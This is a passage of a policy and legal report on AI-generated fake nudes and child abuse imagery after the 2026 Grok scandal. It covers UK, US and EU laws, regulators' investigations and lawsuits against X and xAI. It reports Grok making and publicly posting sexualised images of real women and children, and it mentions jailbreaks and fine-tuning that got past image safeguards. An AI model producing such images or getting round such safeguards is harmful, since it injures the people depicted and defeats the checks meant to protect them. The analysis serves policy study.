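The opposing argument is that most people who misuse a chatbot would never have looked for such a site. Members of the Telegram channels shared about 24,000 manipulated pictures in the year to July 2020. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison is rough, because the Telegram pictures were nudes while the Grok count included much milder images, and image generators had improved a great deal in between. But such a large gap is hard to explain if Grok only attracted people who were already using something else.

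Very small changes in behaviour also matter when a product has many users. If a chatbot has 100 million adult users, and one in 1,000 would make a fake nude of a colleague by typing a single sentence but not by paying an unfamiliar website, the chatbot creates 100,000 new offenders.

Both arguments can be partly right. Suppose a safeguard stops 1,000 people and 300 of them go to a nudification site instead. Then 700 fewer people make such pictures, although the 300 may make more explicit ones. Blocking would still reduce harm unless nearly everyone moved or those who moved did much more harm than before. Blocking also removes a harm specific to Grok, which posted the pictures publicly under the victim's own post.

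Researchers could test whether restricting Grok pushed users to nudification sites by comparing traffic to those sites in the weeks before and after X limited the feature in January 2026, and checking whether it rose more in countries where Grok was popular. Without such a study, we can only guess how many users moved. The Grok surge is still good evidence that convenience leads people to offend who otherwise would not. The possibility that some users will move is therefore a weak reason to leave a mainstream chatbot unprotected, and a better reason to act against the apps as well.

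### Images of people who do not exist

The harms to Ayyub and the girls in Westfield depend on there being a real person, so they are no reason to forbid an erotic picture of an invented adult. Critics can fairly object that the model was trained on photographs of real people who never agreed to it, but that objection to the training data applies to a generated picture of a family picnic too. If people recognise a real woman in the picture, even by coincidence, it makes sense to treat it as an image of a real person.

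Generated CSAM often depicts real children. IWF regularly sees new images of well-known victims, and in 2025 it found subscription sites selling access to AI models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims. A woman whose abuse ended twenty years ago can therefore appear as a child in new abuse images.

Realistic pictures of a wholly invented child can still harm real children by misleading investigators. Many generated images no longer look polished, and some are as grainy and badly lit as real photographs. Analysts often recognise a picture as AI-generated only because they already know the victim, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Police who can't tell may spend days searching for a child who does not exist or, much worse, dismiss a real photograph as fake and leave a child with the abuser. IWF also describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders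 claim that genuine evidence of abuse came from AI.

IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) warns that generative AI is adding to the workload of already overloaded investigators. AI images make up about 1% of those IWF acts on, so the extra work probably comes less from the number of fakes than from doubt about whether any realistic picture is genuine. Poor reports from companies add to the workload. NCMEC lists xAI and Amazon AI Services among 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, though it says both improved in early 2026.

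IWF also argues that generated CSAM feeds sexual interest in children and makes viewers more likely to abuse a child in person, but its summary cites no study for this. Others argue that generated images could replace real ones and reduce the demand for abuse. Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to find out. Comparing people who view such images with people who don't would not settle the question either, because the viewers may have been more likely to offend from the start.

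The case for treating realistic generated CSAM as harmful doesn't depend on that dispute, because the danger to investigations is reason enough. The case is weaker for cartoons, which nobody would mistake for photographs of a missing child. British law also forbids them, but under a separate statute, and the IWF counts them separately. If a cartoon isn't based on a real child, the argument against it is mostly about what it might lead a viewer to do, or how an offender might use it to persuade a child that abuse is normal.

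## Laws on making sexual images and on supplying the tools

A law on fake sexual images can target the person who makes a picture, the person who shares it, the website that hosts it or the company that supplies the system. Lawmakers mostly began by targeting sharing. Britain now also punishes people who make intimate images of adults without consent, and a European Union ban on some of the systems that can make them began to apply on 2 December 2026. Whether a user needed a jailbreak rarely affects the user's own liability, but it can decide whether the company that supplies the image generator is liable.

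### Making an image

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if nobody else sees it. Asking for such an image is a separate offence. Parliament had passed both offences in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but neither was in force when Grok users began digitally undressing women at New Year. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, credits the Grok controversy with prompting the government to act.

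The solicitor Helen Holder explains that the image must look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. The offence therefore does not cover cartoons, and older, stricter laws cover sexual images of children. English law also treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed if only underwear covers them, so an edit that puts a woman in lingerie probably counts. A bikini is more doubtful, because the wording refers to underwear, not swimwear.

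The creation offence depends on the maker's intention and on consent. Getting around a filter is not part of the crime, but it may help prove intention. A man who reworded his request after each of six refusals would struggle to argue that the nude picture was an accident. Someone who asked for a beach portrait and unexpectedly got a nude has a good argument that they did not intend to make one.

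A request that the chatbot refuses is harder to classify, because no picture exists. A prosecutor might use the offence of requesting an image, but that offence seems aimed mainly at people who commission pictures from somebody else, and it may not cover typing an instruction into software.

The United States has no general federal crime of making a sexual fake of an adult, though its CSAM laws can apply to someone who makes one of a child. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would not create a new crime, but it would let victims sue people who made a fake intending to share it. A victim could claim $150,000 without proving a financial loss, but could not sue under it if the person made the fake only for himself.

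The EU's new ban covers the use of an AI system to make these images only when the user is a "deployer", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The ban therefore applies to a business that makes fake nudes, but the case of a man who makes one of his neighbour at home depends on national law. A separate EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise some sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only where the maker also makes them publicly accessible.

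A private user can't become a deployer by jailbreaking a system. For businesses, the ban on use covers deployers who circumvent a system's safeguards or use a system that never had any, according to the recitals (explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026).

A jailbreak usually breaches the provider's terms of service, which lets the company close the account. It is hard to prosecute that breach as hacking in the United States because the Supreme Court read the main federal hacking law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Storm-2139's case is different because Microsoft accuses its members of using other people's keys to get in.

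### Sharing an image

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images online without consent, including what it calls "digital forgeries". To count as a forgery, an image must be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. An invisible watermark doesn't affect that test, because a viewer can't see it.

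If the victim is an adult, the prosecution must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the victim is a minor, the prosecution must show an intention such as humiliating the child or arousing someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish is also a crime, which matters to victims of sexual blackmail.

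The American offence covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not cover most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January. Britain's offence of sharing an intimate image, which includes AI-generated images, uses the broader definition that includes pictures of people in underwear. In December 2025, Canada's government proposed Bill C-16, which would extend the country's offence of sharing intimate images to deepfakes. The bill includes "nearly nude" images, so it would cover pictures of people who are still wearing something.

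"Nearly nude" fits the January complaints better than a list of body parts does, but it is vaguer. A string bikini might qualify, but a one-piece swimsuit probably would not, and Grok kept making images with one-piece swimsuits after X restricted those with string bikinis. A court would also have to decide whether the answer depends on the scene, such as whether the woman in the bikini is at the beach or posed on a bed.

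None of these sharing offences depends on how the picture was made. Someone who reposts a fake may not know whether its maker used a jailbreak, a nudification site or ordinary editing software, and the victim's complaint is the same in each case.

### Hosting an image

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that carry users' posts to give Americans a way to request the removal of intimate images. Platforms must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer-protection regulator that enforces this part of the law. The FTC (2026) also suggests giving each request a number and keeping the victim informed. A violation can cost the platform $53,088.

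The Act's duty to remove copies of a reported picture covers only identical ones. If someone crops the picture or adds a caption, the copy is no longer identical, and the victim may have to file another report. Platforms could use perceptual hashes to catch close matches, but the Act does not require it.

Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) defines a platform by whether it provides a forum for user-generated content. X provides one, including for the pictures that Grok posts there. A chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it probably doesn't, so the victim can't use the Act until somebody posts the picture elsewhere.

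The FTC has nevertheless used the removal rules against nudification companies. It sent warning letters to 12 of them because they seemed to offer victims no way to request removal. The template letter is not a formal finding that a company broke the law. It is also an awkward way to act against the business, since a company could add a complaints form and keep selling fake nudes. The FTC does also warn in the letter that unfair or deceptive practices can lead to action under its older powers.

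In April, Britain adopted the same 48-hour limit in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The wording recorded by Parallel Parliament requires a service to run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take down reported images. A single missed report, which might put a company in breach in the United States, would therefore not necessarily do so in Britain, but a badly designed reporting system could.

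Search engines have a matching duty to stop showing reported images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Ministers can also set up a register of known intimate images and authorise "trusted flaggers" to report on victims' behalf. A company commits a crime if it does not comply with an Ofcom order to meet requirements on such images.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing these images. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures and similar material. They found 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

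That figure should be read with caution, because only eight of the members, all women, had manipulated sexual images live on a site. Another 22 had pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool, and many of the rest appeared only in leftover search results. The study is still good evidence for its argument that removal deadlines come too late, because a page that offers to make a fake nude of a named politician contains no image for her to report.

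### The chatbots that Britain's Online Safety Act misses

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom power over services where users can encounter one another's content, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

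Even when the Act covers a chatbot, an image the chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally in scope only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with one another on the service. For pornographic images, the provider's duty is to use age checks to keep children out. A provider could meet that duty while its chatbot still made fake nude images of real women for adults who asked.

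This is why Ofcom's power to investigate depended on where someone requested the edit. Other users could see the pictures Grok posted on X, so Ofcom could investigate whether X had done enough. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in private conversations on Grok's separate app.

On 12 January, ministers announced that creating and requesting intimate images would become "priority offences", according to a letter to the House of Lords from Hanson and Levitt (2026). Services that the Act regulates must actively prevent priority offences, not merely respond to reports. But the change does not extend this duty to chatbots outside the Act.

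The new Crime and Policing Act lets the technology secretary write regulations that bring unregulated chatbots into the system, with duties to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content. In June, Osborne Clarke described this as only laying the groundwork. Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), expected the government to use its powers through secondary legislation, which ministers can pass faster than a new Act. The power alone imposes no duty on any chatbot, so these chatbots remain unregulated until the regulations take effect.

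How well a chatbot resists jailbreaks would matter under such regulations, because a duty to reduce risk concerns the design of the service. A social network's duty to remove reported pictures doesn't depend on how hard it was to get a chatbot to make them.

### Supplying a system that makes the images

Britain's ban on nudification tools came into force on 29 June 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a program or service for generating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers who consent to the offence, or knowingly let it happen, are guilty too.

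The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the company supplied the tool for that use. ClothOff's product would easily meet this test, because the company sells it for undressing people in photographs. ChatGPT probably would not, although people have obtained nude images from it. Grok would have been a harder case in early January, because it was openly fulfilling many such requests, but the offence did not exist yet.

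A company that meets the test has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without the subject's consent. If users got through only with an elaborate jailbreak that nobody had reported, the company can argue that its safeguards were reasonable. That argument is much weaker if a researcher had reported the jailbreak to the company months earlier and it still worked, and it is hopeless if a plain request was enough.

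The offence covers tools for making fake intimate images even of people who agreed to them, so a company serving adult performers, for example, would have to rely on the defence and show that it took reasonable steps to confirm consent. A website where other people upload models commits no offence if it did not know what the upload was and promptly removes it after finding out.

In October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance to help the police apply the ban. The guidance is not law, and courts will have to decide how much the provider of a general chatbot must do.

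The equivalent offence for CSAM generators is stricter. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, possessing one would be a crime, whereas the ban on adult tools does not cover possession. This matters for downloaded models, which an offender can keep on a laptop without supplying them to anyone. Having taken reasonable steps to prevent misuse is not a defence, but people can defend themselves by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had. As of July 2026, the offence did not yet have a start date.

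The phrase "facilitating the creation of" CSAM could, on its face, worry the developer of any capable image model. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. That indicates the government's aim, but a factsheet does not bind a court, and the statute contains no such exemption. The requirement that someone made or adapted the tool to facilitate the creation of CSAM protects developers better.

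The EU uses product regulation to control supply. The official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit companies from putting on the market systems that generate CSAM, or systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, as European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

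A provider can break the ban in two ways. The simpler one is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make these images. The other applies to general systems such as chatbots, and it has two parts that must both be true:

- The forbidden image is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

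According to the recitals, providers must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, so a successful jailbreak does not automatically excuse the provider. A method that has circulated on forums for months is foreseeable, and after someone reports it, the provider must take reasonable corrective steps. A successful jailbreak also does not automatically prove a breach, because under the recitals measures are acceptable if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of a forbidden image. That suggests a provider need not reach a failure rate of zero.

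The meaning of "reproducible" is open to dispute. If a method works once in 20 tries, as Mindgard's Grok jailbreak might have, one side can argue that anyone with an hour can reproduce it, and the other that the 19 refusals show the safeguards work. To settle the dispute, a regulator would need to know how often known jailbreaks succeed.

"Significant technical modification" is just as uncertain for downloaded models. Switching off an external filter takes little effort, and in one experiment further training on four photographs of a dog brought back nudity that developers had tried to erase. If such small changes are not "significant", the company that released the model may be responsible for what the modified model produces. Under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a company releases its system, including whether the release is open source. For a model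 people have already downloaded, a reasonable correction might be only to add better safeguards to the next release.

Companies must already obey the ban, but the Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines for interpreting it, until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Earlier guidelines cover the AI Act's other prohibitions. In those, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards and forbid prohibited uses in their terms, and expects deployers not to bypass the safeguards.

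Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act applies the lower figure instead. A nudification business with a turnover of €3 million, about the size of ClothOff's reported annual budget, would therefore risk a fine of at most €210,000, and being ordered off the market might hurt it more.

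Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement of the Act's prohibitions as highly fragmented. The amendment should reduce that problem for the largest chatbots, because it makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These systems would normally include ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. National authorities will still have to pursue many of the small nudification sites.

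Federal law in the United States has no comparable ban on supplying a tool, and the states that have acted have taken different approaches. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue those who knowingly help to make or distribute sexual deepfakes. It also puts pressure on hosts and payment companies that keep serving a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence about it. Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of making CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes, a test that general chatbots are unlikely to meet. A Minnesota bill introduced in 2025 proposed penalties of up to $500,000 each time a company let someone use a nudification tool.

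| Law on supply | What makes a supplier responsible | Effect of good safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Knowingly helping to make or distribute sexual deepfakes | Could help to show that the company did not knowingly assist | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas | Sole intent to make illegal sexual images | Evidence of another intent | In force since January 2026 |
| UK, adult images | A reasonable person would think the tool was for this use | A defence, if the company took all reasonable steps | In force since 29 June 2026 |
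| UK, CSAM | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool meant for CSAM | No specific defence | Passed, but not in force in July 2026 |
| EU | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable outcome without adequate safeguards | Can keep a general system outside the ban | Applied since 2 December 2026 |

### One picture under three sets of rules

Suppose Marcus saves a photograph of his colleague Elena and asks a chatbot to undress her. The chatbot refuses, so he finds a jailbreak on a forum and uses it to get a realistic nude image of her. He keeps the image for a week, then posts it on a social network under her name. Elena reports it at nine on a Monday morning. A researcher had told the chatbot's provider about the jailbreak a month earlier, but the provider had done nothing.

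| What happened | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus made the picture and kept it | No federal crime, though a state law may apply | A crime | Outside the AI Act's ban on use; national law decides |
| Marcus posted it | A federal crime if he meant to harm Elena or did harm her | A crime | National law decides for now |
| The network received Elena's report | It must remove the picture by nine on Wednesday | The new duty sets the same limit for its removal system | It must act promptly, but has no fixed deadline |
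| The provider ignored the warning | No federal ban on supplying the tool | It may lack a defence, but only if a court finds that it supplied the chatbot for this use | It may have broken the ban by failing to correct reported misuse |

In the first three rows, the jailbreak matters only as evidence of what Marcus intended. In the last row, the provider's month of inaction matters more than the jailbreak. If Marcus had invented the method that morning and the provider had blocked it by the evening, the provider would have a much better case in both England and the EU.

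If he had asked for a bikini instead, the Take It Down Act would probably not apply, and it would be arguable whether the English offences did. The EU's ban would not apply, because its recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly dressed people that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. The ban followed the Grok scandal, yet much of what Grok posted on X was that kind of picture. The recitals give try-on apps as an example of what the exclusion allows.

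If Elena were 16, the law would be much harsher. Making or even possessing a sexual picture of her could be a serious crime in the United States and England. The EU's ban on CSAM generators, which has no exception for consent, would also apply to the system.

### Free speech and wrongful removal

Critics of the Take It Down Act mostly accept that publishing a fake nude of a real person should be illegal, but they are concerned about the removal system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued before the Act passed that people could misuse the system to remove lawful material and that short deadlines would push platforms towards automatic filters. Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

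The financial incentives support the critics. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty of $53,088, while the Act shields it from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith. Suppose a moderator thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is valid, and that the regulator would penalise every mistake. The expected cost of leaving the picture up is:

0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $531

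Few single posts are worth $531 to a social network. The regulator will miss most mistakes, so the expected cost is lower, but it would have to be very low before carefully reviewing a post became cheaper than removing it. A journalist who publishes a censored intimate image to report on abuse could have the post removed, as could an adult performer whose rival files a false complaint.

Supporters reply that a valid request must include a signature, enough information to find the image and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. Delay also does damage that a later decision can't undo. One fake image of Taylor Swift was viewed 47 million times. This is a good reason to remove a picture quickly, but not to keep a lawful one down. Congress could keep the 48-hour limit, let the person who posted the picture appeal, and penalize knowingly false requests.

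Bans on tools raise a different free-speech problem, because the same program can make lawful art and illegal fakes. The EU's legislators argue in the recitals that their ban is a justified limit on expression. Apart from the ban on CSAM, it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable adults, and it requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards from general systems. Providers may still develop the technical ability to make images. The ban does not cover cartoons or erotic pictures of invented adults.

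Britain's version leaves more to the courts, and a developer who meets the reasonable-person test must then prove its own defence. A large company can produce test results and records of every fix, but someone who releases an image model as a hobby may have neither, even if the model was never meant for nudity. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026) examined whether the offence was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights before Parliament passed it, but whether it is fair to small developers will depend on how strictly courts read "all reasonable steps".

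American lawmakers have less freedom to pass such laws. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that banned realistic sexual images of children even when no real child was involved, because it also covered lawful speech. Laws limited to images of identifiable people are easier to defend in court because they protect someone's privacy and reputation. A ban on a general image generator would probably be harder to defend than a ban on a service that advertises undressing women in photos.

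The digital-rights network EDRi accepts that the harms are real, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls the EU's ban rushed and argues that lawmakers should have used the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. Waiting for that review would have left general chatbots without a specific EU rule for longer, which is a fair reason for haste after January. But because lawmakers hurried, the ban took effect before its guidelines were ready. EDRi also points out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits, so a European firm could keep selling a banned nudification tool outside the EU.

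## Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law. Most of the other authorities that opened cases at the start of the year still seem to be investigating, and none is known to have fined X or xAI over the images. The main changes to Grok came in January, when governments were blocking it or threatening to.

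### Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, announcing a temporary block on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines blocked the chatbot on 16 January, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI committed to removing tools that had raised child-safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced extra safety measures. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X sent the government a letter describing its steps against misuse, but kept the option of blocking Grok again.

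Those promises were less reliable than they sounded, since Grok was still granting most of the Reuters reporters' requests in late January. Users in Manila or Kuala Lumpur may have gotten different results, because some of xAI's limits depended on local law. But a government could have run the same test with a consenting volunteer's photograph before restoring access to Grok.

A national block also stops people from using Grok for homework or translation, and anyone with a VPN (a service that makes a user appear to be in another country) can usually get around it. On 9 January, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, left open the possibility of blocking X itself, which would have been far more drastic. Musk called Starmer's government "fascist", and Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it blocked X.

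Japan's response was much milder. On 9 January officials summoned X's Japanese subsidiary and gave it written questions, which it had not answered a week later. Japan's AI law has no penalties, so the government could do little more than issue official advice.

### Where the investigations stand

| Authority | Start of the Grok case | What it is examining | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
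| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Whether X protected people from illegal content | Open, with no provisional finding by 14 October |
| California attorney general | 14 January | Whether xAI broke state law | No outcome known |
| Canadian privacy commissioner | January | Use of people's personal information | Violation found in June |
| European Commission | 26 January | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | Undecided in early December |
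| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | Data protection at X and xAI | No decision known |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | February | Data protection at X | No decision known |
| Paris prosecutors | Early 2026, within an older case | Suspected complicity in distributing CSAM, and sexual deepfakes | Investigating judges in charge since May |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its staff found that accounts not verified as adult could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and in October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content. It made no finding on that part and may return to it.

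Ofcom's narrowed investigation leaves out the age-check problem, which had little to do with Grok. It still covers X's duties on intimate images and CSAM, which were the reason for the case. One of those duties is to assess the risk of illegal content, and the Online Safety Act requires a new assessment before a significant change to a service. Ofcom could therefore find X at fault for launching the photo editor without a proper assessment, even if X reacted well afterwards.

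If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond, so a fine before 2027 is unlikely. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to stop doing business with X, or to block X in Britain.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its case stops national regulators from enforcing that Act over the same suspected breaches, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). The Commission also widened an older investigation to cover X's use of Grok to recommend posts. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency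 rules, a matter unrelated to the images of undressed women.

X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which assessed Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that X should have covered all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X or a system related to it. This is hard to dispute for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. X has a better argument for leaving out the separate app, which people can use without opening X.

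One of the reports rated the spread of CSAM on X a "low risk item". X's discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with whether children could get onto the platform, and much less with what adults might do with children's photographs.

Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules, since the illegality of CSAM is less open to dispute than that of most harmful content. Vergnolle counts at least 23,000 CSAM images, but that figure is CCDH's estimate for sexualised images of children, a broader category that may include some legal images. The Commission can decide whether X should have assessed the risk without determining whether each image was legal.

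### Why privacy law reaches further

Data-protection law avoids two of the gaps in the laws on intimate images. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whatever she is wearing, so a data-protection regulator doesn't have to decide whether a bikini counts as nudity. The regulator can also examine pictures made privately in Grok's app, which Ofcom said it could not investigate under the Online Safety Act.

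The Irish commission is X's lead privacy regulator in the EU because the company's European base is in Dublin. It can pursue its inquiry alongside the European Commission's case because data protection is a separate body of law. The Irish commission is checking whether X had a lawful basis for using people's photographs, built privacy into the product and assessed the likely effects beforehand. X could argue that the user who requested the edit was responsible for how the photograph was used. That argument is less convincing than it would be for a program on the user's own computer, because X and xAI designed the feature and ran it on their own systems.

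In Canada, the privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X in January to examine whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information to make deepfakes. The commissioner published the finding on 11 June. Canadian privacy law generally requires meaningful consent, and even with consent, a company may use the information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A woman who posts a holiday photograph for people to see hasn't necessarily agreed to let strangers use a chatbot to undress her in it, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable person considering that use appropriate.

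The commissioner reached this conclusion in about five months, faster than Ofcom or the European Commission. But he cannot fine a company under the federal privacy law, and only a court can issue a binding order.

### The criminal investigation in Paris

When ministers reported Grok's images to French prosecutors on 2 January, the prosecutors were already investigating whether X had manipulated its algorithms and fraudulently extracted data. On 3 February investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for questioning on 20 April, but Musk did not appear.

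In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X and xAI, under formal investigation. In France this requires serious or consistent evidence, but it is not a conviction and may not lead to a trial. If Musk fails to appear, the judges can issue a warrant, which has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation.

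The judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for them to do so in a book due out on 2 September. Musk had called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, before it covered Grok's images. A prosecutor's book about an ongoing case may help his lawyers make that argument, though it doesn't weaken the evidence.

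Prosecutors must connect the companies or their executives to crimes, which is harder than showing that a risk report left something out. They suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Proving this would undermine any claim that the images were an accident.

Irish police have mostly investigated individual reports rather than the company. By 3 March they had 244 investigations linked to Grok's images, about half of them involving CSAM.

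### The people suing over their own images

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, found that people were using Grok to make sexual images from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. She sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. She had considered using the Take It Down Act, but that law gives victims no right to sue, so her lawyers argue that Grok is an unsafe product.

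In American law, a claim of defective design usually depends on whether the company could have made the product safer at a reasonable cost. St. Clair has useful evidence of this, since X could have let users edit only their own photographs, and rival chatbots refused requests that Grok accepted. Her lawyers still have to persuade a court that a chatbot counts as a product. Traditional product law also deals mainly with physical injury, so humiliation may not be enough.

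xAI responded by suing St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Winning this point would change where a court hears the case, but wouldn't show that Grok was safe.

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California on 16 March, alleging that a Grok user turned their photographs into CSAM without their knowledge. Sexual images made from one teenager's high-school yearbook and homecoming pictures circulated online, according to Harrison Dupré. The teenagers want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. The order could matter more to other children than damages, because xAI could pay damages and leave Grok unchanged.

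In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued the company on 3 June for misuse of private information. English courts ask whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weigh that against freedom of expression. A fake image may still count as private information even though it reveals nothing true about Asato's body. On a similar point, the Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether it is true or false. The freedom-of-expression argument for a sexual fake of a politician also looks weak, since the image gives voters no information about her work.

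None of these cases is known to have produced a final ruling on whether Grok was defective or misused anyone's information.

In another lawsuit, a woman who was sexually abused as a child alleges that xAI trained its AI on images of her abuse, according to Jonniaux (2026) in *Pédocriminalité*. Jonniaux calls the case a legal first because it targets the model itself. To prove her claim, the woman would need evidence about xAI's training data, and the company holds most of that evidence. If she won, better checks on the model's outputs would not remedy the wrong, and a court might have to consider whether xAI must destroy the model. The FTC has required companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data, but it did so in settlements it negotiated as a regulator.

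### Governments suing for misled consumers

In January, 35 state attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter calling on it to stop Grok making sexual deepfakes. Most of them sued much later, if at all. Baltimore sued xAI under consumer-protection law on 25 March. Virginia and Oregon brought similar cases on 23 November, and New Mexico sued on 1 December.

Virginia's case depends largely on what the companies told the public. Rankin reports that the state alleges X's January statements about no longer undressing real people were misleading, because people could still make such images with Grok's separate app and website. X can reply that its announcement concerned only the Grok account on X. A court would then have to decide whether an ordinary reader would have understood that limit.

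Grok's reputation complicates this theory. xAI advertised it from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems refused, and people who chose it for that reason can hardly claim they expected the strictest filters. But many of the women in the pictures had never chosen Grok. They had photographs on X and, at most, the company's assurance that strangers could no longer use Grok to create undressed images of them.

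Oregon goes further, alleging that the companies failed to disclose serious defects they knew about, and that releasing Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The last claim could succeed even if all the companies' public statements were accurate.

The possible penalties depend on how the courts count. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. If a Virginia court treated X's January announcement as one violation, the penalty would be trivial. If it counted 10,000 misled consumers separately, the total would be:

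10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million

Oregon is asking its court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. Both states also want the companies to give up any profits from the violations, and they want court orders barring further violations. An order that specified which edits Grok must refuse would affect users more directly than a fine, provided someone tested whether the companies obeyed.

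### Blaming users and claiming immunity

xAI's main public defence is that "bad actors" deliberately got around its safeguards. It acted on this argument in July by suing a Grok user, a 67-year-old man, in Texas, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026).

xAI may still be liable even if a user is guilty. Under American product law, manufacturers must generally account for misuse they can foresee, and campaigners had warned xAI about this misuse in August 2025. A jury may also be able to split the damages between the user and the company.

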